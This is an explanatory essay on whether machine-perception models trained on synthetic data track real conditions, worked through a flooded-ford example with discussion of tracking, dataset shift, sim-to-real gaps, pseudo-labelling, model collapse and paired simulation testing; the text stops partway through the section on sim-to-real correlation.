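# Can AI perception trained on synthetic data be trusted to track the real world?

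## What does it take for a perceptual output to track the world?

Machine perception uses artificial intelligence to turn readings from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and other sensors into statements about the surroundings, such as that a pedestrian is crossing, a weld has a crack or a road is under water. Engineers usually collect examples that pair a sensor reading with the right answer, then adjust a model, usually a neural network, until its outputs match the answers. They rarely write the rules by hand. Because real examples are often expensive or dangerous to collect, many developers now use software to generate some or all of them. That raises the question of when the output of a model trained on such examples counts as evidence about a real place.

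Flooded roads make a good test case. *Automatic detection of passable roads after floods* (Ahmad, Pogorelov and colleagues, 2019) treated passability as a machine-learning task, with social-media photos and satellite images as input. A simple hypothetical case is a ford, where a country road runs through a stream. A camera on a pole faces the crossing. Every few minutes a model labels the latest picture "passable" or "impassable", and a roadside sign shows the result. The local council has set the limit for passability at 30 cm of water at the deepest point of the roadway.

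### The chain from the water to the driver

Four steps lead from the water to the driver's decision. The depth of the water (the state of the world) affects the light that leaves the scene (the physical signal). The lens and chip turn that light into a grid of numbers (the sensor reading). The model turns the grid into a word (the output), and the driver takes the word to mean that the car will get across (the claim). In *Knowledge and Scepticism*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1988) pointed out that the intermediate stages of any such chain can occur, and produce the usual belief, without the fact that usually causes them.

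The light reaching the camera may carry too little information to determine the water's depth. Muddy water hides the roadbed, so the camera receives light only from the surface and from whatever sticks out of it. Fuad and Qian (2026), in *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery*, adapted a vision-language model (one that takes pictures and text together) to estimate flood depth. They state that pixels do not yield the depth without prior knowledge of vehicle geometry, so they give the model the vehicle's tyre height and ground clearance along with the picture. A marker post at the ford could serve the same purpose. Without a post or car in view, 20 cm and 60 cm of brown water may look nearly identical, and later processing cannot recover the difference.

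The camera can fail too. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Floodwater Level Reasoning for Cloud-Edge Collaborative Monitoring*, built a system that grades street flooding on small computers near the cameras and sends low-confidence pictures to a central server. They concede that a dirty lens also produces low confidence, so the system forwards a useless frame as if it were a difficult scene. A frozen frame would be worse, because if the camera keeps resending yesterday's picture of low water, the sign can read "passable" through a night of rain even when the model is working correctly.

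The model may also turn a good picture into the wrong word, the failure most tests check for. A correct word can still mislead. Fuad, Qian and Zhu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, put the depth at which an electric car's battery risks runaway overheating at roughly 15 to 25 cm. At 28 cm, the ford's sign would correctly read "passable" under the council's rule, and the driver of an electric car would wrongly conclude that it was safe to cross.

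Automated drivers can also fail at this last step. In April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi entered a flooded road in San Antonio and the water swept it into a creek, according to ConsumerAffairs in *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis*. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to the US road-safety regulator's report, quoted by the Los Angeles Times in *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), the software "may allow the vehicle to slow and then drive into standing water". ConsumerAffairs adds that the cars could detect the water. If so, at least part of the fault lay in how the cars acted on a correct output. The problem continued after the recall. Waymo halted its Bay Area service on November 18, CBS News reported in *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026).

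### Tracking

Suppose the ford stays within the limit on 350 days of the year, and someone replaces the camera with a painted board that reads "passable". The board is right on 96% of days, but nobody should rely on it to decide whether to cross, because it also reads "passable" on the other fifteen.

What the board lacks is tracking. An output tracks a state when it is right about the state and would have been different had the state been different. The idea comes from the theory of knowledge. Nozick asked what a true belief needs in order to count as knowledge, and proposed two conditions on a person S who truly believes p:

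- if p were false, S would not believe p;
- if p were true, S would believe p.

Nozick calls these conditions *variation* and *adherence*, as *The Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* explains. The board has adherence because it reads "passable" on every passable day, but it has no variation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* states the variation condition relative to a method, and the ford shows why this matters. If the water were too deep, a warden might close the road, and drivers would stop believing that they could cross, but the warden would deserve the credit. To judge the camera and its model, we should hold them fixed and ask what they would have output if the water had been deeper.

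Suppose a real model replaces the board. In all its training pictures, deep water came after heavy rain and was brown, while shallow water was clear, and the model learned to use only the colour. The test pictures come from the same seasons, so it gets all of them right. One dry morning the ford is 20 cm deep, the water is clear, and the model correctly outputs "passable". But the operator of an upstream reservoir sometimes releases clear water. If the operator had done so that morning, the ford would have been 60 cm deep and still clear, and the model would still have output "passable". The model therefore did not track the depth, even though its output that morning was correct and its test score was perfect.

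Without the reservoir, the same model would track passability fairly well, because only rain could make the ford deep and rain turns the water brown. Nozick makes a similar point about a traveller who looks at a real barn in a district full of papier-mâché copies. The traveller does not know that it is a barn, because a copy would have produced the same belief. If the only copies were in another country, the traveller might well know. Tracking therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the model, so a model that tracks passability at one ford may not do so at another.

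Philosophers still disagree about whether knowledge consists in tracking. Barrington's *Where Tracking Loses Traction* presents thirteen counterexamples to Nozick's theory. That dispute matters less at the ford, where the driver needs a sign that changes when the water rises, whether or not this counts as knowledge. A more practical difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened had conditions been different. *The Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* mentions Sherri Roush's alternative, which uses conditional probabilities. For the ford, these would be the probability of "impassable" given deep water and the probability of "passable" given shallow water. Engineers can estimate both by counting, but only over the cases that somebody collected. If none of the deep-water cases was a reservoir release, the estimate carries no information about reservoir releases.

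### Test sets and the reference measurement

Developers usually divide their examples into three sets. They fit the model on the training set, use the validation set for choices such as when to stop training, and score the model on the test set, which they keep out of both earlier steps. Zhou and colleagues split 2,000 pictures into sets of 1,600, 200 and 200, and graded each picture on four levels: no floodwater, under 15 cm, 15 to 30 cm, and over 30 cm. They then added 1,000 pictures from street cameras in Tianjin, which differed from the rest in place and source.

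Their model graded 92.0% of the ordinary test pictures correctly and 87.6% of the Tianjin ones. ResNet-101, a conventional image classifier, fell from 83.5% to 63.6%. The researchers rendered none of these pictures, so this kind of drop can occur without synthetic data, whenever the test set differs from the deployment distribution, the mix of situations a system encounters in use. Even the Tianjin set only approximates that mix, because it has equal numbers of pictures at each level (250), while real streets are mostly dry.

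The score can also mislead because the answers themselves can be wrong. Accuracy is the share of the *n* test pictures *x*ᵢ for which the model's output *f*(*x*ᵢ) equals the answer *y*ᵢ. The *y*ᵢ are the reference measurement, the independent measurement or label that the scorer treats as the truth. Zhou and colleagues had two annotators judge each level from the picture, and a third settle persistent disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.80. Most disagreements were between the two deepest levels, whose boundary is the ford's 30 cm limit. The model's reported 99% recall (the share of real cases it catches) on "high-risk" Tianjin pictures doesn't show whether it can tell these two levels apart, because both count as high-risk. The labels are also not fully independent, because the annotators and the model judge from the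 same picture. If the picture hides the depth, they can make the same mistake, and the model's answer then counts as correct. A gauge on the roadbed would not share this error because it doesn't rely on the picture.

Reference measurements can also be too coarse to test a claim. Fuad and colleagues report an average error of 0.40 cm on rendered floods, where the reference is the depth set in the simulator. Their 300 real photographs are labelled only as no flood, below 30 cm, or above 30 cm. Their best variant reached 98.62% on these photographs, but a model that output 25 cm for a true depth of 5 cm would be counted as correct, despite an error fifty times the synthetic average. The centimetre accuracy may well hold up on real streets, but it can't be checked with labels this coarse.

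### Kinds of synthetic data

Synthetic data is data that software makes, in whole or in part, in place of data a sensor would record from the world. Kinds of synthetic data differ in where the image and its label come from.

A rendered picture is made from a three-dimensional model of a scene. Fuad and colleagues used Unreal Engine 5, a game engine, to make 2.81 million flood pictures with water depths from 0 to 40 cm. Each picture's depth label is the number that set the water level, which is why Fuad and Qian can claim "zero labeling error". That claim holds inside the simulator, but it doesn't establish that a real flood that looks like the picture would have the same depth.

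A generative model learns from many existing pictures how to produce new ones, for instance from a written description. This process doesn't have to set a water level, so the correct answer for each picture has to come from the description or from somebody's judgement. Generation and simulation are often combined. *MultiFloodSynth* (Kang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), for example, used generative models to help build a virtual city and then simulated floods in it.

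Altered data begins with a real recording. *ClimateGAN* (2021) describes a system that paints floodwater into photographs of ordinary streets. The houses are real, but the software determines where the water goes and how it looks.

Finally, a real picture may have a synthetic label. Zhou and colleagues needed text annotations for 1,800 flood pictures to train a comparison model, so they had Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Pro draft them. Human annotators then corrected the drafts one by one. Without that check, the comparison model would have learned Gemini's mistakes as correct answers.

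### How training data and the world can differ

Let X be the input (the picture) and Y the true state (whether the water is over 30 cm). P(X) describes how often each sort of picture turns up, such as pictures taken at dusk, with a van in the ford, or with brown water. P(Y|X), "the probability of Y given X", describes how often the water is over 30 cm when the picture looks a certain way. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) uses "dataset shift" for any difference in the joint distribution of X and Y between training and use.

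In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states these conditions formally, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. The first snow at the ford causes covariate shift because white banks make the pictures unlike the training pictures, but water at the 30 cm mark on the post still means 30 cm. A model that had learned P(Y|X) perfectly everywhere would still work, but real models learn it where they have examples and extrapolate elsewhere.

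In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. Suppose a flood scours 40 cm of gravel out of the roadbed. A week later the stream is back at its usual mark on the post and the picture is the same as before, but the water is 60 cm deep where it used to be 20. The old answer is now wrong for that picture, and the change can't be detected from the pictures alone.

A change in how common floods are can also alter P(Y|X), which is easy to miss. *Dive into Deep Learning* calls covariate shift the natural assumption where X causes Y, but at the ford the depth causes the picture. Take a murky sort of picture that occurs in 40% of deep-water cases and 10% of shallow ones. In a training set with equal numbers of both,

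P(deep | murky) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.80.

At a ford that is deep one day in twenty,

P(deep | murky) = (0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.17.

The frequency of each class can change even when water and light behave as before. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* treats this as a separate type of dataset shift, called prior probability shift. It changes what a murky picture is likely to show. Developers who balance their classes, as Zhou and colleagues did, introduce this shift deliberately.

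### Why the origin of the data matters

Training searches for the function *f* with the smallest average error over the training pairs. With enough data and a flexible enough model, *f* approaches the P(Y|X) of those pairs, whatever their source. If a camera recorded the pictures and a gauge recorded the depths, the real world determined that relation, at least for the places and days recorded, whereas if software rendered the pictures, whoever built the scene determined it.

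Details as small as tyre height can matter. The sedan that Fuad and Qian rendered has tyres 63 cm high. If water reached 45% of the way up a wheel, a model trained only on that car would estimate a depth of about 28 cm and output "passable". On a real car with 70 cm wheels, the water would be 31.5 cm deep. Fuad and Qian guard against this error by supplying the tyre height, but then somebody at the ford has to know it for each passing car.

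*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) identifies an obstacle to measuring how far the simulator's relation departs from the world's. A common measure averages the gap |*f*_S(*x*) − *f*_T(*x*)| over the inputs seen in deployment, where *f*_S is the labelling rule behind the training data and *f*_T is the rule in deployment. For an input that never occurs in training, *f*_S(*x*) has no fixed value, so the average is ill-defined. If real pictures of the ford fall outside the range of the rendered ones, the training data alone cannot show whether the relation holds for them.

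Rendering can show the same scene at 20 cm and at 60 cm with the light, the colour of the water and the cars unchanged, which a roadside camera cannot do. For their single-vehicle pictures, Fuad and colleagues combined each of seven vehicle types with nine depths and four weather and lighting conditions, so rain occurs at every depth. A model trained on these pictures gains little from using the weather as a substitute for depth, which is a real advantage over the photographs from which the ford's model learned to rely on brown water. A model trained on the rendered pictures may still have learned how Unreal Engine draws water against a tyre, and finding out how much that resembles the water at the ford requires pictures of real floods.

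## How well do systems trained on synthetic data perceive real scenes?

The reality gap is the difference between a synthetic observation or result and its real counterpart. Researchers usually measure it by training a model on synthetic pictures and testing it on real ones. The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on rendered pictures of screws, washers and other machine parts, and it found about nine in ten of the parts in real photographs. In *How Real is CARLA's Dynamic Vision Sensor?*, Tan, Pavan Kumar and Chakravarthi (2025) trained a detector on simulated traffic, and it did very badly when the test included real recordings. Part of the difference comes from how the software makes the data.

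### Rendering a picture

SynthRender, a program that Araya-Martinez and colleagues built on the 3D package Blender, starts with a computer model of each part's shape and a material that determines how its surface reflects light. For each picture, the program picks a background and a table surface at random, places the camera within set limits of distance and angle, and sets the brightness of three lamps. It then drops the parts onto the table in a physics simulation so that they come to rest as real parts would. A path tracer follows rays of light as they bounce around the scene to compute the colour of each pixel.

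The labels come from the same scene description. Since the program has the position of every washer, it can output each one's bounding box, outline and distance from the camera without anyone labeling the images by hand.

Synthetic images often represent materials poorly. Design models have ideal surfaces, while some of the real parts in the test photographs were scratched or rusty. Polished steel is even harder to render because the image of a steel ball is mostly a reflection of the room, so the renderer must also reproduce the room accurately.

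Simulated sensors can also differ from real ones. Tan and colleagues studied event cameras, which don't record whole frames. Each pixel reports separately, at the moment when its brightness has changed by a set amount:

L(x, y, t) − L(x, y, t − δt) = p · C

Here L is the logarithm of the brightness at pixel (x, y), C is the threshold, and p is +1 if the pixel got brighter and −1 if it got darker. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, imitates an event camera by comparing each rendered frame with the next. In this study the simulator advanced in steps of about 33 milliseconds, whereas a real event camera has microsecond resolution. Tan and colleagues add that the simulated stream lacks realistic noise and is too regular in time.

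A renderer can also show only what somebody has built. In *Depth Anything V2*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2024) found synthetic pictures too "clean" in colour and too "ordered" in layout. Their synthetic training sets had no people and little variety in the sky, and even their largest model, when trained on those sets alone, misjudged the distance of clouds and of a human head. Similarly, the single-vehicle flood pictures by Fuad and colleagues cover four weather and lighting conditions, so a model trained only on them gets no examples of other conditions.

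### Generating a picture or a video

Image generators are usually diffusion models. During training, software adds noise to existing pictures and a neural network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by a written description. A video model does the same with many frames at once, which helps a car keep its shape from one frame to the next.

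Developers can control an image generator more tightly by giving it a layout, a depth map or the outlines of objects. The layout can then also serve as the label. If it places a van in the lower left, the developer can reuse the van's box. But Araya-Martinez and colleagues warn that a generator may shift an object's edges or change its shape and size, so somebody needs to check that the box still fits. A renderer avoids this error because it produces the picture and the label from the same scene.

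Suppose a developer asks an image generator for a van standing in 40 cm of water at the ford from the previous section. The generator may produce a convincing picture of a van in 25 cm of water, which makes the label wrong. Generated weather can have a similar fault, since nothing in the denoising steps forces the spray behind a car to match the car's speed. The noise in the picture will resemble that of the cameras that took the training pictures, which may be quite unlike the camera on the pole. The generator's training data also contains few examples of rare objects, which are often the objects developers want more data for.

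In return, a generator offers far more variety than a designer could build by hand, including clutter, odd paintwork and unusual lighting.

### Scoring a detector

An object detector outputs boxes, each with a class name and a confidence. To decide whether a box is correct, a scorer computes its intersection over union (IoU) with the reference box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a predicted box is the right size but sits a fifth of its width too far to one side, the two boxes share 0.8 of one box's area and together cover 1.2 times that area, so the IoU is 0.67.

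The scorer then sorts the boxes by confidence and works down the list from the highest. At each step it computes the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of real objects found so far). The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision for that class. The mean over all classes is the mean average precision, or mAP, often reported on a scale from 0 to 100.

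For mAP@50, a box of the right class counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.50. The stricter mAP@50:95 averages the scores at ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The shifted box above passes at 0.50 but fails at six of the ten thresholds, so a detector can score well on mAP@50 and much worse on mAP@50:95.

Araya-Martinez and colleagues rendered 4,000 pictures of 32 kinds of part, using 3,200 for training and 800 for validation. They then tested on 508 real photographs, some taken in direct sunlight and some by a camera on a robot, containing 19,672 labelled parts. Their best detector scored 99.3 mAP@50 on the rendered validation pictures and 95.1 on the real photographs, a drop of about four points. On the stricter mAP@50:95, it fell about fourteen points, from 97.2 to 82.9. A second version, with realistic materials chosen by hand, lost about seven points on mAP@50 and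 sixteen on mAP@50:95.

So most of the loss was in the position and fit of the boxes, which matters little for counting washers but a lot for a robot that has to pick one up. The scores on real photographs may also be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same 508 photographs to compare many rendering set-ups and to report the result for the best one.

### Randomising, adapting and adding real data

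Domain randomisation varies whatever the renderer is likely to get wrong. (A "domain" here is a source of data with its own look, such as a game engine or a particular camera.) If washers appear in every colour and under every kind of light, colour no longer predicts the label, so the detector has to use shape. It may then treat a real photograph as one more variation.

The early form of the method drew each setting evenly from a wide range. SynthRender uses a guided form, which keeps the variation physically plausible. For the lamps, it sets the total light in scene number f out of N to

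E(f) = E_max · u^γ, with u = f / (N − 1).

If γ is 1, the light rises evenly from dark to full strength over the set. If γ is 2, half the pictures get light at no more than a quarter of full strength. The researchers chose an uneven schedule because even sampling produced too many overexposed pictures, which a properly adjusted industrial camera would rarely take.

Making the synthetic images more realistic did little to help the detector on real photographs, and sometimes hurt it. Training on parts with random materials beat training on parts with carefully chosen materials by 2.6 points of mAP@50. In another test, the detector scored 86.6 when trained on renders of camera scans of the real parts, and 92.8 when the same scanned shapes were given random materials. The researchers explain that the scans had captured the room's shadows and lighting, which the detector learned as if they belonged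 to the parts. Materials that an AI tool generated from a single photograph also did poorly, at 85.9, even though the shapes were exact. Replacing random backgrounds with a scan of the actual test environment made almost no difference (92.1 against 92.5).

Removing the physics simulation from the best set-up, by contrast, reduced performance more than removing any other single ingredient. A plausible explanation is that the way parts lie on a table, and therefore the size they appear, helps identify them, while the table's colour does not.

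Randomisation also discards potentially useful information. The detector trained on random materials confused rubber rings with metal washers more often when their outlines matched. Araya-Martinez and colleagues therefore recommend hand-chosen materials for controlled settings where material reliably distinguishes the parts.

Domain adaptation takes the opposite approach and brings the synthetic and real sides closer. Developers can adapt the data, by scanning real objects as above or by using a network to make rendered pictures look more like photographs. They can also adapt the model. In adversarial training, they train a second network to classify pictures as real or rendered from the model's internal features, and train the model to produce features that make this classification fail. This needs real pictures but no labels for them. It can go wrong when the real and rendered pictures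 differ in content. If half of the rendered pictures show floods and the real ford is nearly always dry, matching the two sets of features may make the features of some dry scenes resemble those of flooded ones.

A much simpler measure is to randomly change the colours of the training pictures. In *Training Deep Learning Models on Synthetic Images*, a thesis from the German Aerospace Center, Rüter (2026) evaluated more than 1,700 model variations trained on pictures from game engines and tested on real ones. Colour changes improved the results significantly, which suggests that differences in colour account for much of the gap. Results also varied widely between models and depended strongly on the backbone, the part of the network that turns a picture into general-purpose features.

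Finally, developers can mix in real data. Araya-Martinez and colleagues added between one and ten labelled photographs to their best rendered set:

| Real photographs added | mAP@50 | mAP@50:95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1 | 82.9 |
| 1 | 97.1 | 85.9 |
| 3 | 97.9 | 88.1 |
| 5 | 98.5 | 89.3 |
| 10 | 98.8 | 89.7 |

Five real photographs recovered 3.4 of the 4.2 points between real and synthetic scores on the looser measure, mAP@50, but only 6.4 of the 14.3 points on the stricter one. The claim that a handful of real pictures closes the gap therefore largely holds for finding parts, but not for locating them precisely, where more than half the gap remained. Still, the improvement took very few photographs, and more rendering would not have achieved it, since the last increase in the number of rendered pictures had raised mAP@50 by just 0.2 points.

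### Why a synthetic validation score isn't enough

The two best detectors in the parts study each scored 99.3 mAP@50 on their own rendered validation images. On real photographs, one scored 95.1 and the other 92.5. A developer with only the validation scores would have had no reason to prefer either detector.

The validation pictures come from the same program as the training pictures, so they share its mistakes. If the renderer always draws a steel ball with the same crisp highlight, a detector that relies on that highlight will pass validation. Rendering more validation pictures would not expose the mistake.

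Mixing some real data into the validation set doesn't necessarily fix this. Tan and colleagues trained seven detectors on event-camera recordings of traffic, replacing simulated recordings with real ones in equal steps, from none to 86%. On a validation set that was about half real and half simulated, the detector with 71% real training data scored highest, with an mAP of 33.2, and the one with 86% scored lowest, with 12.2. But on test recordings from day and night, the 86% detector scored 15.7 and the 71% detector 13.0, so choosing by validation score would have meant rejecting the better of the two.

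The detector with no real training data scored 4.3 on that test. The rise from 4.3 to 15.7 is strong evidence that the simulated camera is a poor substitute for a real one, but it doesn't measure the size of the gap, because Tan and colleagues trained no detector entirely on real recordings. They trained only one model per mixture, so some of the rise could be due to chance. They also describe the test set as fully real in one place and about half real in another. Even the best score is low, probably in part because the task is hard or the amount of data is small.

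### When synthetic labels are better than real ones

The strongest case for synthetic data comes from monocular depth estimation, in which a model estimates the distance of each pixel in a single picture. Labels for real pictures usually come from a depth sensor, from matching two camera views, or from reconstructing a scene from many photographs. Yang and colleagues point out that depth sensors fail on glass, matching fails on blank or repetitive surfaces, and reconstruction fails when things move. A model trained on such labels learns their errors. *SeeGroup* (2026), a paper on the depth of transparent objects, also calls the lack of reliable real measurements a major obstacle and notes that many researchers therefore use rendered scenes.

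For a new version of their depth-estimation model, Depth Anything, Yang and colleagues replaced all the labelled real training images with synthetic ones. On a public test of transparent and reflective surfaces, the new version scored 83.6%, against 53.5% for the first version and 25.9% for MiDaS, an older model. The score, δ₁, is the share of pixels whose estimated depth is close enough to the reference, commonly within a factor of 1.25. None of the three models had trained on data from that test.

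These numbers don't isolate the effect of the labels, since the second version also used a larger model to produce its training data. A smaller experiment comes closer. The researchers trained on the same set of real photographs twice, first with its original labels and then with labels produced by their model trained on synthetic data. On a test of judging which of two points in a picture is nearer, accuracy rose from 80.2% to 89.7%. Since the photographs were the same, the original labels were evidently worse.

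Real pictures still did a great deal of the work. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a large "teacher" model on 595,000 synthetic pictures with exact depth labels.
2. Use the teacher to estimate depth in 62 million unlabelled real photographs.
3. Train smaller "student" models on those photographs, with the teacher's estimates (pseudo-labels) as the answers.

The third step exposes the student models to real skies, crowds and cameras that the synthetic sets lack. Training the smallest model on the pseudo-labelled photographs instead of the synthetic pictures raised its accuracy on the two-point test from 89.8% to 95.3%. The large model's accuracy rose less, from 96.0% to 97.1%.

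The teacher's backbone, DINOv2, had also learned general visual features from 142 million images before it was trained on any synthetic depth data. Among models of similar size trained on the same synthetic data, δ₁ on a standard set of indoor scenes was 0.976 with the DINOv2 backbone, 0.950 with BEiT and 0.469 with SynCLR. "Trained on synthetic data" is therefore an incomplete description of Depth Anything V2, because its depth labels came from synthetic scenes but it also learned from many real photographs.

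On conventional tests the second version was no better than the first, and on some it was slightly worse. Yang and colleagues reply that the reference measurements in those tests are wrong on mirrors and thin structures, so a better model can get a lower score. This is reasonable, because the reference errors on mirrors are visible in the published examples. They built their own test, the two-point comparison, on which the large second version scored 97.1% and the first 88.5%. But the new test is also easier. Human annotators judged which point was nearer, and where disagreements between models helped select the pairs, the researchers kept only pairs whose predicted depths differed by more than a factor of three. A high score shows that the model can put clearly separated things in the right order, but it is little evidence that the model can measure distances to within centimetres.

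In *Plausible Is Not Proven*, Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) examined the remaining errors on 654 indoor pictures. The small version of Depth Anything V2 placed 97.3% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the sensor's depth, which at 4 m allows any estimate from 3.2 to 5 m. The other 2.7% formed 6,325 separate patches. Ali and colleagues note that the apparent errors on mirrors and windows may come from the sensor instead of the model. They also tried to sort the patches by cause, such as a blank wall or a reflection, but their automatic labels agreed with those of human raters only at chance level, so the sorting does not establish what caused the errors.

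Ali and colleagues also adjusted the model's output to fit the sensor readings before calculating the 97.3%. Depth Anything V2 outputs relative depth, which is correct only up to an unknown scale and shift, so they fitted both values separately for each picture. At the ford, such a model could show that the van is nearer than the marker post, but converting that into metres would require known distances in the scene or further training on metric depth.

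Later work has kept synthetic labels and tied them more closely to real measurements. For the next version, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Anything 3*, trained a teacher on a much larger collection of synthetic scenes. Where a real picture came with rough sensor depth D, they chose the scale s and shift t that minimise

Σ (s · D̃ + t − D)²

over the pixels with a usable reading, where D̃ is the teacher's estimate. The method sets aside readings that fit badly. In the result, the fine detail comes from the teacher and the overall distances come from the real sensor. Lin and colleagues report that the new model outperforms the second version at estimating depth from one picture, and it can also combine several views of a scene.

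A pixel on a window has two correct depths, one for the glass and one for whatever lies behind it. Most models output only one, but the system in *SeeGroup* predicts several layers. Clear water at the ford poses the same problem because the surface and the roadbed appear in the same pixel, and the driver needs to know the distance between them.

### Training models on the outputs of models

The Depth Anything V2 student models learned from another model's outputs. If developers repeat this step many times, training each new model on data generated by the last, the data can represent the real world less and less accurately, which researchers call model collapse.

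When each generator is trained on the previous one's pictures, rare cases disappear first. Suppose one in a hundred pictures of the ford shows a release of clear water from the reservoir. A generator learns these proportions perfectly and produces 100 new pictures, each with a 1% chance of showing a release. The chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next generator, trained only on the new pictures, has no release to learn from, and neither does any generator after it.

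Quantities become narrower as well. Suppose each model fits a bell curve to n water depths and then draws n new depths for its successor. The standard (maximum-likelihood) estimate of the variance is on average slightly too small, by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After T generations the expected variance is

σ² · (1 − 1/n)^T,

where σ² is the variance of the real depths. With n = 100 and T = 100, about 37% of it is left. The average depth wanders too, because nothing pulls it back towards the real one.

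Both calculations assume that each generation's data completely replaces the last and that nobody checks it, but developers can avoid both conditions. If the original 100 pictures stay in every training set, the reservoir release can't disappear, although its share may shrink as generated pictures are added. In the bell-curve example, if 10 of the 100 depths in each generation are new readings from a gauge, the expected variance settles at about 95% of the real value.

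Keeping real data therefore works well against the loss of variety, but less well against a consistent bias in the generator. If each generator makes the water 1 cm too shallow on average and 10% of the readings are real, the average of the training data eventually settles 9 cm too low, because each generation inherits nine-tenths of the previous error and adds to it. (If d is the final error and b the new bias, d = 0.9 × (d + b), so d = 9b.) Without real readings, the error would grow without limit. Real data also cannot include a reservoir release that nobody photographed, however large its share of the training data.

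Depth Anything V2 is far from the worst case. It has only one step from teacher to students, and its photographs are real, so unusual scenes don't vanish from the inputs. The teacher's errors can still pass to the students, so Yang and colleagues ignored the tenth of each pseudo-labelled picture where the student's estimates differed most from the teacher's. This removes isolated mistakes better than consistent ones, because a student can learn to reproduce consistent mistakes, and its estimates then match the teacher's. Lin and colleagues fit the teacher's estimates to real sensor depth, which provides an outside check on scale.

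### Which tasks transfer well

Tasks transfer best when the answer depends mainly on shape, because a designer can copy the shape of a manufactured object almost exactly. Machine parts on a table, for example, suit synthetic training. Rüter also found synthetic pictures suitable for dividing views from a low-flying aircraft into regions by type, and for detecting the drogue, the basket at the end of a refuelling hose into which a pilot steers the aircraft's probe.

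The same kind of detector does worse when an object's appearance depends mostly on its material. In the parts study, the detector trained with hand-chosen materials missed many more small steel balls than the one trained with random materials. It had apparently learned the simulator's reflections, which did not match those on real steel under real lamps.

The detector also has trouble with parts that differ only in size. When one such part appeared alone in the picture, the detector named it correctly in 41 of 51 cases, well above guessing but below its usual accuracy. Most of its errors were mistaking the part for a larger one. It could judge size partly because the researchers had limited the simulated camera to the distances used in the real set-up. Moving the real camera farther away would make a large washer look like a small one, and the detector would probably confuse them.

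Transfer was worst where the simulator had to imitate an unusual sensor as well as the scene. Darkness weakened it further. Even the detector that Tan and colleagues trained on the most real data reached an mAP of only 12.6 on night recordings.

The ford falls in between. Rendered pictures would probably be enough to teach a model to find a van and its wheels. Its estimate of the water's depth, however, would depend on a thin strip of pixels where the water meets the tyre. Mud, ripples and reflections determine how that strip looks, so in this respect floodwater is more like polished steel than a screw.

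## How is a simulator checked against the world it imitates?

Developers also use simulators to test finished systems, including those trained on real recordings. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) explains why makers of automated cars do this. Showing that a car's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road, and a change to the software can require new evidence.

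A simulator can mislead its users in two opposite ways. If it is easier than reality, a system passes in simulation and then fails on the road, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence. If the system fails only because of an error in the simulator, the result is a false alarm. For the flood model at the ford, a simulator that always drew a crisp waterline on the tyres would create false confidence, and one that drew dusk too dark would raise false alarms. False alarms waste engineers' time on defects that don't exist and can lead developers to reject a good system. But somebody investigates a false alarm, while nobody has a reason to investigate false confidence until the system fails in use.

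### Running the same test twice

Paired testing can reveal both errors. Testers run the same system on the same task in simulation and in reality, then compare the results pair by pair.

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) compared a simulator with a real room, using a small wheeled robot. The researchers put cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, scanned it in 3D and loaded the scan into Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation. Nine navigation models then steered both the real robot and a virtual copy along the same five legs, three times in each of three obstacle arrangements, for a total of 810 runs. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated runs take less than a minute.

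Suppose testers at the ford collect 100 pairs of real and simulated scenes, and the flood model passes a scene if it outputs the right word:

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 80 | 8 |
| Fails in simulation | 4 | 8 |

The two verdicts agree in 88 of the 100 pairs, but the model passed the simulated versions of 8 of the 16 real scenes it failed. Of its 12 failures in simulation, 4 were false alarms.

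If the testers repeated in reality only the scenes that the model had failed in simulation, perhaps because those scenes look the most interesting, they would fill in only the bottom row of the table. They would learn about false alarms, where the model fails in simulation but passes in reality, but not about false confidence, where it passes in simulation and then fails in reality.

### High scores in the wrong order

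Developers often use a simulator to choose between several versions of a system. For that purpose the order of the scores matters more than their level. Kadian and colleagues therefore proposed the sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC), which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores:

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

Here sᵢ and rᵢ are the simulated and real scores of system i, and s̄ and r̄ are their averages over all systems. The coefficient is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, near 0 if there is no linear relation, and negative if systems that do better in simulation tend to do worse in reality.

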